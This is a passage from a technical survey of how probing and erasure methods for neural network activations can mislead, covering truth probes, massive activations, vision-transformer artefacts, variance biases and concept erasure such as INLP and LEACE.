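Here q(C) is the true answer to question q for the network, and S_e(q) is the answer derived from explanation e. In ordinary probing, the questions are about the labels of inputs, the permitted explanations are linear maps from activations to labels, and the error is the classification loss. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only member of E with the lowest risk, perhaps up to harmless symmetries.

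The preprint's smallest example of non-identifiability is a network that copies an input bit X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Setting B to zero leaves the output correct, and so does setting A to zero. If a researcher tests only whether part of the network can reproduce its normal output, the explanations "A does it", "B does it" and "A and B do it together" all have zero error. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 separates them, because the output becomes 1, which the B-only explanation can't predict. In large networks, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the explanations, and finding them is an open problem according to the preprint.

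Besides random networks, the preprint recommends testing against networks with a single block reset, partly trained checkpoints, shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. The choice has to suit the claim. A random rotation is a sensible test for claims about individual neurons but a poor one for an ordinary linear probe, which can learn weights rotated to match and score just as well. The preprint also recommends reporting uncertainty and stating which explanations remain possible. It acknowledges that a researcher could still choose a class of explanations that favours a preferred answer.

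The preprint discusses several objections to the proposal. Some researchers expect better methods to fix the problem without a general statistical framework, but many of the fixes so far, such as restricted probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical. Others believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the aim is to find it. The preprint argues that they also need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from others. Even a reader who doubts the general theory has strong reason to use random baselines and report uncertainty, because the three probing experiments show how much a conclusion can change without them.

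### Neighbouring words

A trained network may also store useful information other than the linguistic structure a researcher is looking for. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to predict the words around a given word from that word's activation alone. The probes had one hidden layer of 64 units and 8,282 possible output words.

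A probe on BERT's third layer identified the next word correctly 62.3 percent of the time. The best accuracy for the previous word was 51.2 percent, in layer 2. Accuracy was 24.2 percent for words two steps away and 14.7 percent for those three steps away. A probe on the initial word vectors, before BERT had mixed in any context, identified a neighbouring word only 6 to 12 percent of the time. These figures understate the information a probe could use, since a wrong guess such as "boys" for "boy" may be just as helpful for predicting grammar.

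A probe could infer relations between words even when it receives only one activation at a time, as in many studies, though many researchers assume it can't. If the activation of "greet" in "the boys greet the guy" also encodes the word "boys", a probe could predict that the subject is plural just from the identities of nearby words. Kunz and Kuhlmann call the idea that a probe uses only these identities the context-only hypothesis. They argue that researchers who claim to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject it.

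The usual controls can't rule out that a probe gets its score from neighbouring words. In a control task the labels are random, so neighbouring words don't help predict them, and a probe that relies on context scores badly. A probe could therefore be very selective while using only neighbouring words. Comparing BERT with its initial word vectors doesn't help either, because those vectors contain little about the neighbours. A randomly weighted network mixes in context, but a trained network may preserve the neighbouring words better, and this alone could give it a higher score.

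If a layer encoded syntax explicitly, its advantage over the initial word vectors should be largest when the probe has few training examples. Kunz and Kuhlmann found the opposite for BERT's sixth layer. A probe trained to name the grammatical relation between two words was more accurate on the word vectors with up to 1,024 training examples, and more accurate on the sixth layer only with more. Vector size also affected accuracy. Concatenating ELMo's word vectors with themselves adds no information, but it put them ahead of the first layer for most of the early training range.

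These results also weaken an argument based on the order of layers. Several studies had found that probes predict parts of speech best from lower layers and more complex syntax best from middle ones, an order that resembles the stages of a traditional language-processing program. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that a word's direct neighbours are easiest to read from BERT's lower layers and more distant words from its middle layers, which could produce the same pattern.

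They did not show that a probe given only the neighbouring words would match one trained on BERT's activations, so the context-only hypothesis remains only a possibility. Conditional probing could test it by measuring what the activations add to a baseline of the neighbouring words.

### Training data in which the property is useless

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, changed the network's own training data. They used natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the model tell the three answers apart. In a second set every subject was singular, and in a third every object was singular. They trained comparison models on equally large samples of the ordinary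 data and probed both groups for the property that had been held constant.

The table shows the probe's accuracy on one of their encoders, which processes each sentence in both directions and averages the results. Chance accuracy is 50 percent.

| Property | Word vectors at the start | Ordinary data (%) | Property held constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pre-trained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | Pre-trained | 79.5 | 78.8 |
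| Object number | Pre-trained | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Tense | Random | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | Random | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | Random | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Across all four encoders, holding the property constant in training lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Memorised words can't explain the result, because the words that carried the property in the probe's test data did not appear in its training data. Much of the accuracy came from the pre-trained word vectors, but with randomly initialised vectors the probes still beat chance and did about equally well whether or not the property varied in training.

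The experiment shows that a researcher who saw 82.9 percent could not infer that tense was useful to the model, because the figure would have been almost the same if it were useless. The ordinary models may still have used tense. One weakness is that Ravichander and colleagues sorted sentences by automatic rules, which agreed with the original labels of the probing data 88 to 89 percent of the time, so some sentences in the restricted sets probably had the wrong tense or number.

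They avoided this problem with artificial strings. A model had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings, unrelated to the answer. Probes could still detect the *c* well above chance. Making the model's activations smaller reduced the probes' accuracy but did not affect the main task, which suggests that models with spare capacity keep information the task does not require. Making the probe larger did not consistently improve its accuracy.

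Training with the property held constant shows directly that high probe accuracy does not imply the property is useful for the task. This method takes a lot of compute because it requires training a new model for each property, and Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers. They add that a probe's failure is sometimes more informative than its success.

### Probes for truth and knowledge

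Researchers would like to use probes to detect whether a language model treats a statement as true, even when its output is false. Labelling the training data is difficult because researchers know which statements they believe, but not which ones the model treats as true. A probe trained on human labels could learn to predict human opinion, or anything else that separates the true statements in the data from the false ones.

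*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Burns and colleagues, introduced a method that needs no labels for training, contrast-consistent search (CCS). For each question, the researcher makes two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No", and saves the model's activations for both. After normalising the two groups separately, to remove the obvious difference between the words "Yes" and "No", the researcher trains a linear probe p to minimise

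[p(x⁺) - (1 - p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

averaged over the questions. The first term is small when the probabilities of the two answers add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of the probabilities is close to zero, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to behave like this.

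Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve zero loss by outputting any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and suppose the probe outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 - h. The probabilities add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the consistency and confidence terms are both zero, even though the probe's outputs depend only on the number of letters in the question.

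They also proved a more general result for a symmetrical version of the loss. Replacing any probe's output p with 1 - p on any chosen set of questions leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe with the same loss can give any pattern of answers. Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

The researchers used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and treated each review's sentiment as the knowledge to find. They then added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With the original prompts, CCS and two standard unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, predicted sentiment well. With the added words, their accuracy fell to chance. The two standard methods instead separated the "Banana" prompts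 from the "Shed" prompts, and so did CCS in a substantial number of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

Random words at the end of a prompt are unlikely in practice, so the next experiment added an opinion instead. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. All three methods learned Alice's opinion and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. A further experiment used texts on various topics, and the prompt described Alice's general position without giving her opinion of each text. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her opinion on texts about companies, but the probes did relatively well on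 other topics.

A plot of Chinchilla's activations showed two large groups according to Alice's opinion, each with smaller groups according to the review. The activations therefore still contained the information about the review, and the methods failed because another feature was more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the results depended on unimportant details of the prompt and that CCS made similar predictions to principal component analysis, which doesn't use the consistency condition. This suggests that CCS originally succeeded mostly because of the contrast pairs and not because of any special property of truth.

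Labels would help in these experiments, because Alice's opinion was random and so did not predict the correct answer. If Alice were always right, labels would not help, because a probe for her opinion would score the same as a probe for truth. Only examples where she is wrong could distinguish the two. Some researchers have tested truth probes on datasets the probes were not trained on, and *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites work in which directions for truth transferred to such datasets. Transfer makes it unlikely that a probe's success is due to a quirk of one dataset, but the datasets could all share a confound, such as true statements being more widely believed. Adding a random distractor, as Farquhar and colleagues did, is an easy way to check an unsupervised method. Passing this check would rule out only that distractor, and a real dataset may contain many others.

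### Surface-text baselines

When two groups of texts differ in wording, a probe may separate them without using anything the network computed. Braun's August 2026 preprint discusses this problem in detecting whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The natural approach is to train a probe to distinguish the suspect questions from questions the model has not seen. But researchers have often taken the unseen texts from a later period, so the two groups differ in topic and style. Braun cites a study in which a classifier separated such groups well without any access to the model.

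Braun therefore trains a second probe on features that do not depend on what the model has computed or memorised:

- the average of the token vectors, before any layer has processed them
- sequences of three to five characters
- simple statistics such as length and the share of punctuation marks
- how likely another language model, one that has not seen the questions, finds the text.

Subtracting this probe's accuracy from the accuracy of the probe on a layer's activations gives the layer's "excess separability". Braun did not test a truth probe, but the same comparison would suit one because true and false statements in a dataset may differ in length or vocabulary.

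The subtraction was unreliable. In simulations without contamination, Braun counted how often the largest excess across layers was significant at the 5 percent level.

| Number of surface features | Accuracy of the surface probe (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 60.9 | 53.0 |
| 1,200 | 57.0 | 98.8 |

The difference between the two groups was the same in every row. But a probe with more features needs more data to find the useful ones, so the surface probe became less accurate as the number of features grew, and after the subtraction this loss of accuracy looked like evidence of contamination in the network. A researcher who added features to be thorough would have found contamination in almost every clean model. Any comparison of a large activation vector with a small set of text features, or the reverse, could have this problem.

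Braun's alternative measures how accuracy changes from layer to layer. It takes a weighted sum of the accuracies at each layer, with weights that sum to zero, so that the surface probe's accuracy cancels out. This works only if surface differences are equally easy to read at every depth. When Braun made these differences up to 50 percent easier to read in later layers, false positives rose to 71.7 percent. The rate fell back to 5.0 percent when Braun split the unseen texts into two groups, measured how well probes could separate the groups at each layer, and subtracted the result.

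On real models from the Pythia family, this correction was too noisy. Its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the random variation against which Braun tested the result. When Braun allowed for that noise, the p-value of the only significant finding rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method found no contamination in any model, including models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the benchmark questions. Braun leaves open whether these models contain no readable trace of that training or the method is too weak to find one. The preprint has a single author and no known replication.

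## Features of the activations themselves that mislead probes

Even with sound labels and a simple probe, a probing result can mislead because of how networks scale and store information. A few very large coordinates can determine how similar two activations look. A network can use two properties equally but represent one with ten times the variance of the other. A layer can also hold information that an earlier layer computed.

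### Coordinates that dominate similarity

Researchers often compare activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and -1 for opposite ones:

cos(u,v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|)

Cosine similarity sums one term per coordinate, so a coordinate that is large in every vector can outweigh all the others. For example, the vectors u = (100, 3, -1) and v = (100, -3, 1) are exact opposites on their last two coordinates, which alone would give a similarity of -1. Including the first coordinate raises it to (10,000 - 10)/(10,000 + 10), or about 0.998.

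In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found such coordinates in four transformer language models whose activations have 768 coordinates. In the last layer of XLNet, one of the four models, a single coordinate averaged 180, while the rest averaged about -0.08. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates that contributed most to the similarity of random pairs of tokens. The table shows how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining coordinates explained.

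| Activations | One coordinate removed (%) | Three removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, last layer | 81.9 | 23.2 |
| BERT, last layer | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 56.6 | 30.1 |
| XLNet, last layer | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Word2vec (older word vectors) | 99.8 | 99.3 |

Zeroing the coordinates that dominate similarity scores in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the model's predictions. These coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, so the scores partly reflected punctuation and position.

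These coordinates also distorted comparisons between layers. Earlier studies had found that similarities between word representations in late layers hardly matched human ratings, and concluded that those layers represent word meaning poorly. Timkey and van Schijndel standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The match improved in almost every layer, and late layers did about as well as middle ones.

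Subtracting the mean was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also varied a lot. Suppose the first coordinate in the example is 110 for some tokens and 90 for others. Subtracting the mean of 100 leaves 10 and -10, so (10, 3, -1) and (-10, 3, -1) have a cosine similarity of -0.82 even though their other coordinates are equal.

A linear probe is less vulnerable than cosine similarity to coordinates with large values, because it can give them small weights. But it needs large weights to use coordinates with small values, so a probe trained with strong weight decay may miss information in them. Standardising the activations first avoids this, though the probe's weights then no longer describe a direction in the original space.

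### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a massive activation as a number in an activation vector whose size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In one layer of the open language model LLaMA2-7B, the largest number was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. Each text had at most four massive activations. They always appeared in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values hardly depended on the text.

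The researchers then overwrote these four numbers in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95 to 36.75 percent and made its perplexity infinite. Setting them to their average values left accuracy at 68.94 percent. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm.

The four numbers carry almost no information about the text, but the model depends on them as constants. A researcher who had tried only zero ablation might therefore have concluded that they hold vital information. Sun and colleagues found that attention heads direct much of their attention to the tokens that contain these numbers.

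This is consistent with the small effect of zeroing large coordinates in GPT-2 and XLNet. Timkey and van Schijndel intervened only in the last four layers, whereas Sun and colleagues intervened in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B, so the change affected nearly all of the model's computation. "Outlier" also has more than one meaning. Other researchers had reported coordinates that are large at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found ten of these in LLaMA2-7B, and none contained massive activations.

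*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to the normalisation and MLP weights of one layer. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single input coordinate of one MLP controls whether these activations appear.

The purpose of massive activations is less clear. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether they are a side effect of using one residual stream for everything. It gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the models rebuilt the same massive activation inside it. This is evidence that massive activations do something useful, although the models were small. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that massive activations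 grow during training along with the model's resistance to small changes in its token vectors, but this is a correlation. These four papers are preprints, and their explanations have no known replication.

*Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, an ICML 2026 paper, found that massive activations and the concentration of attention on a few tokens need not occur together. Changing where the transformer normalises its activations separated the two. A simple precaution when probing is to repeat the analysis without the first token and the punctuation tokens, where the largest activations often occur.

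### Image patches that describe the whole image

A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and turns each into a token, but a token's activation does not always describe its patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that the network had repurposed some tokens for internal computation. These tokens had unusually long activation vectors and lay mostly in uninformative background areas.

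According to a summary in *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), the long tokens were less useful than ordinary ones for reconstructing their own patch, but more useful for recovering information about the whole image. A probe might therefore correctly detect that an image contains a dog from the activation of a patch of sky, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the network had placed the dog in the sky.

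Darcet and colleagues trained networks with extra blank tokens, called registers, which took over this role and left the patch tokens free of artefacts. They proposed that the network uses such tokens to store information about the image. Sun and colleagues instead argued that both registers and massive activations in vision transformers act as constants that don't vary between images. Both accounts could be right, because a token can have a few very large coordinates that stay constant and still carry information about the image in the others.

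Later work removes the artefacts from existing networks. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) edits the few neurons that create the long tokens. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds registers to a copy of a network and trains the copy to imitate the original. Linear probes outlined objects and estimated depth better on the copy than on the original. The artefacts had probably obscured some of this information, but the training also changed the copy in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the artefacts.

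Researchers also need a rule for which tokens count as artefacts. Darcet and colleagues counted tokens whose activation vectors were longer than 150, a cutoff that may not suit a network whose activations have a different scale. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), a preprint that compares several architectures, instead takes the longest 2 percent of tokens in each model. This works at any scale, but it labels 2 percent of tokens as outliers even in a network without artefacts, so researchers also have to check that those tokens behave differently from the rest.

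### Simple properties take up more variance

Many methods for exploring activations focus on whatever varies most. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether variance is a good guide to what a network computes. They trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 bits to give two separate answers. The easy answer was the value of one bit, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The trained network gave both answers perfectly on new inputs.

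They then regressed the last hidden layer's activations on each property to measure how much of the variance it explained. The easy property explained over 50 percent and the hard one about 5 percent, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later essay on the same experiments. Both properties had the same role at this point, since a linear classifier read each answer from the layer.

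Steering confirmed that the network used both properties. Adding or subtracting a multiple of the difference between a property's two average activations could reverse the corresponding answer on every test input without affecting the other answer, except when the change along the hard direction was extremely large. Reversing the hard answer took a smaller change. When a property's two values are equally common, the variance it explains is a quarter of the squared distance between the two averages, so a tenfold difference in variance means about a 3.2-fold difference in distance. Neither the variance a property explains nor the effect of equal-sized changes shows how much the network relies on it. Ranking by variance would put the easy property first, while ranking by the effect of equal-sized changes would put the hard one first.

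The effect on variance-based analyses was large:

- Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. The top two components were enough for a perfect score on the easy answer, but the hard answer stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.
- Representational similarity analysis compares networks by which inputs have similar activations in each. Two networks trained on the same hard properties could look less alike than either looked to a network trained on easy ones.
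- Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many rarely active features, learn by minimising squared reconstruction error. Lampinen and colleagues expect them to favour high-variance properties too, but did not test this.

A probe trained on correct labels can find a property that explains little of the variance in the activations. The probe is more likely to mislead when the labels fit two properties. Lampinen and colleagues trained linear and non-linear classifiers on the activations to predict a label that an easy property and a hard one predicted equally well. When both properties were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

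The experiment also shows that when a probe scores only slightly higher on a trained network than on a random one, this is poor evidence that the trained network doesn't use the property. A linear probe could read the easy property from the untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy, so training could barely raise the probe's score, but the trained network still used that property.

Part of the difference in variance came from the order of learning, since training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a complex property in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps, which spreads the property's variance over more patterns. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard property first and counted the variance explained by every combination of that property's four input bits.

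Rare properties also explained less variance, partly because a property present in 10 percent of inputs has a variance of 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9), compared with 0.25 for one present in half of them. But simple properties don't always explain more variance than hard ones. In some image networks, shape explained more variance than colour, though the networks learned colour first. In the small network, the hard property explained slightly more variance under one combination of training settings. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction.

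Weighting every direction equally would not solve the problem either. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the small network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer must be irrelevant to its behaviour. Ablation and steering help, but researchers usually use the same variance-based methods to choose what to intervene on, so they may confirm that one property matters and never test the others. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the network's behaviour and checking whether the known representations account for it.

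Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, is an extreme case. It shows that a system can compute with information that no simple probe could read. It is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why trained networks tend towards more readable formats. The controlled experiments use small networks and artificial data, and the size of the effect in large language models is uncertain.

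### Information that later layers inherit

In a transformer, the residual stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁)

where F_ℓ is what the layer adds. Suppose layer 3 adds 2w for plural subjects and -2w for singular ones, and no other layer writes anything along w. A probe could then read number at layer 3 and at every later layer, even though only layer 3 computed it. Accuracy might even peak at layer 6, if that layer happened to cancel some unrelated variation along w, so the layer with the best probe need not be the one that computed the property. For a fixed direction, the difference w·h_ℓ - w·h_ℓ₋₁ is more informative, because it equals the layer's own contribution, w·F_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁).

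In the preprint *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) use a related idea to choose a layer. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness on every layer of two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. A probe's score is the dot product of the activation with the probe's direction. They define the "belief layer" as the one where the average score of positive examples rises most from the layer before, provided the probe's accuracy there is close to its peak. In Gemma, the belief layer was layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness.

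The steepest rise may not occur where the network first works out the property. Probes could already detect toxicity in early layers of Gemma, and two first-layer features that respond to insults and slurs contributed substantially to predictions of the toxicity score throughout the network. Layer 22 may therefore have strengthened an existing signal. The definition also uses only positive examples, so a layer that raised the scores of toxic and harmless text equally could qualify. Because each layer has its own probe, part of a rise can come from the difference in direction between probes.

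### Features that move the probe and features that move the output

Palit and colleagues also asked which parts of the network produce the probe's score. They replaced each MLP layer with a transcoder, a model that approximates the layer's output as a sum of a few active features. They then built two attribution graphs, which trace how these features contribute to a chosen number. One graph was for the next token's score, the usual choice, and the other was for the probe's score. They ablated the features found only in the probe graph, those found only in the next-token graph, and those found in both.

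The table shows the probe's average score in Gemma at each belief layer. The figures in brackets are the share of prompts whose most likely next token changed. The ablations used 50 prompts per concept.

| Concept | No ablation | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
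| Sentiment | 28.3 | -12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | -21.4 | -16.4 (0%) | -20.9 (92%) | -11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Removing the probe-only features lowered the probe's toxicity score by 60 percent without changing any next token. A probe's score can therefore depend heavily on computation that has no visible effect on the model's next token. That computation may still affect later tokens, which the experiment did not measure.

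Palit and colleagues go further and conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on separable circuits. This is less surprising given how they selected features. They counted a feature as probe-only if it was missing from the output's graph, so it was likely to have little effect on the output. Output-only features were likewise likely to have little effect on the probe. The shared features also matter, since removing them lowered the toxicity score slightly more than removing the probe-only ones and changed the next token in 38 percent of prompts. For truthfulness, removing the shared features affected the score far more than removing the probe-only ones.

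The output-only sets were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets, and Palit and colleagues did not ablate random features for comparison. Some of the changes to the next token may therefore come from removing hundreds of features of any kind. In Llama, removing probe-only features again left the next token unchanged and shifted the score for three of the concepts. The truthfulness probe was only 55.2 percent accurate at its belief layer, and removing its roughly 11 probe-only features barely changed the score. No independent replication is known.

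## Experiments that erase what a probe found

Harding's test for whether a network uses a property requires removing information about that property without affecting information about other properties, which is hard to do and to check.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the kind of repeated projection that Lasri and colleagues later applied to BERT:

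1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weights give zero. For a property with two values, this removes one direction.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the commonest label.

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so a single projection can remove them all. A probe for k labels has k weight vectors, so each round can remove up to k directions.

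Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors. At first, a linear classifier could separate words with male associations from words with female ones with 100 percent accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, but a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 percent. INLP had therefore prevented only linear probes from detecting the distinction.

### Amnesic probing

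Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test whether BERT needs the properties that probes find in it. They erased a property from the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for words that were visible in the input, which BERT normally predicted correctly about 94 percent of the time.

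| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
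| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags did far more harm than removing 264 random directions, which is good evidence that the last layer's output depends on something in the erased directions. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, with accuracy well above the roughly 59 percent that always guessing the most common label would have scored. But erasing them did no harm, so BERT doesn't seem to use them at this point, though it may have used them in an earlier layer.

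The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Erasing them removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many at random did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words in the input, both methods left an accuracy of 4.67 percent, so that comparison gives no evidence that grammatical relations matter more than anything else in the activations.

The kinds of errors also help show what the erasure removed. When BERT had to predict masked words, erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3 to 16.6 percent, but its accuracy on nouns only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent. In one case it predicted "rotate" instead of "and". One would expect a model that had lost information about parts of speech to confuse grammatical words with nouns and verbs in this way.

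A second control tests whether the erasure removed other information. Elazar and colleagues attached the correct labels to the erased activations and retrained the output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3 percent for the 12 tags but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had probably removed unrelated information. Successful recovery is weaker evidence that an erasure removed nothing else, because retraining may also help the model compensate for unrelated damage, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge.

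Erasing a property from one layer doesn't keep it out of later ones. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 tags from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. INLP leaves non-linear information in place, and a later layer can make it linear again. Later components can also make up for a removed one (self-repair). So a network may use a property even if erasing it has little effect on the output.

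### Linear erasure in a single step

INLP often removes more directions than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that projecting out one direction, the difference between two groups' average activations, hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Projecting out that one direction also changed the similarities between other words less than INLP did.

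*LEACE* (2023) explains why erasing one direction can be enough. The paper proves that, under cross-entropy or any other convex loss, linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every label. By Jensen's inequality, a linear probe's average loss on the inputs with a given label is at least its loss at their average activation. If that average is the same for every label, the probe can do no better than it would if every input had that activation, in which case it would give every input the same prediction.

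The method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal with the formula

r(h) = h - W⁺PW(h - μ)

where μ is the average activation over all inputs, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions along which the labels' averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Of all the maps that multiply by a matrix, add a constant and make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. In the earlier example, with singular sentences near 4 and plural ones near 6, LEACE would move both groups to 5 instead of 0, if they were equally common.

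LEACE removes at most k - 1 directions for a property with k labels. For the 41 grammatical relations in the BERT experiment, it would remove at most 40, whereas INLP removed 738, so much of the damage in that experiment was probably unnecessary.

The guarantee covers only linear probes. In the earlier two-bit example, where y = x1 XOR x2, the average activation at the copying layer is (0.5, 0.5) for both values of y, so LEACE would change nothing there, even though the next layer computes y from those activations. *LEACE* proposes erasing the property from every layer in turn, so that a later layer can't bring it back in linear form.

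Even for linear probes, the guarantee covers the loss but not every measure of success. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a preprint, points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when its average is the same for both labels. Suppose examples with one label always score 0, while examples with the other score -1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but if the labels are equally common, a threshold at -0.5 sorts 83 percent of examples correctly.

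The guarantee also applies to the dataset as a whole and not to each part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of data on people in various professions. A probe might be unable to predict gender across all of them but still predict it among the nurses. If the network treats nurses differently from other people, it could still use gender for them.

### When the property correlates with the task

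Erasure can also remove information other than the target. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that this can happen even when the target has separate features and a probe could predict it perfectly from those alone.

In their illustration, a network classifies people by profession and does not use gender. Each activation has two coordinates, m for profession and g for gender, which correlate in the data. A good gender probe would use only g. But training favours a probe with a large margin, meaning that even the examples closest to its boundary are far from it. If m helps separate those examples, the probe gives it some weight, even though g alone would give 100 percent accuracy.

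Suppose the resulting direction is w = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting it out gives a new profession coordinate:

m' = m - 0.6(0.6m + 0.8g) = 0.64m - 0.48g

Two people with the same profession, m = 1, but different genders, g = 2 and g = -2, now have m' = -0.32 and m' = 1.6. A classifier that uses the sign of this coordinate assigns them to different professions. The classifier ignored gender before the erasure but depends on it afterwards, and further projections can't undo the mixing. If the probe used only m, the first projection would destroy the profession information and leave gender untouched.

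Kumar and colleagues then tested this on real text. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to erase was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never", which are more common in contradictions. They first trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so that the classifiers would not learn to use it, then applied INLP to the activations. Ideally this would have had no effect, but accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the answer correlated in the data used for the erasure. On two tasks with tweets, it fell below 60 percent.

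Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues used an artificial dataset in which they could change the concept directly in the text and the concept agreed with the correct answer 80 percent of the time. The original classifier ignored the concept, but when its accuracy first began to drop during INLP, changing the concept shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percent.

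A researcher who applied amnesic probing to these classifiers would wrongly conclude that the classifiers had used the concept. Removing random directions as a control may not reveal the mistake, because a probe's direction, unlike most random ones, tends to partly align with the task's features. Giving back the concept's correct labels is a better check, but when the concept correlates with the answer, those labels also help to predict it, so accuracy may recover even if the classifier never used the concept.

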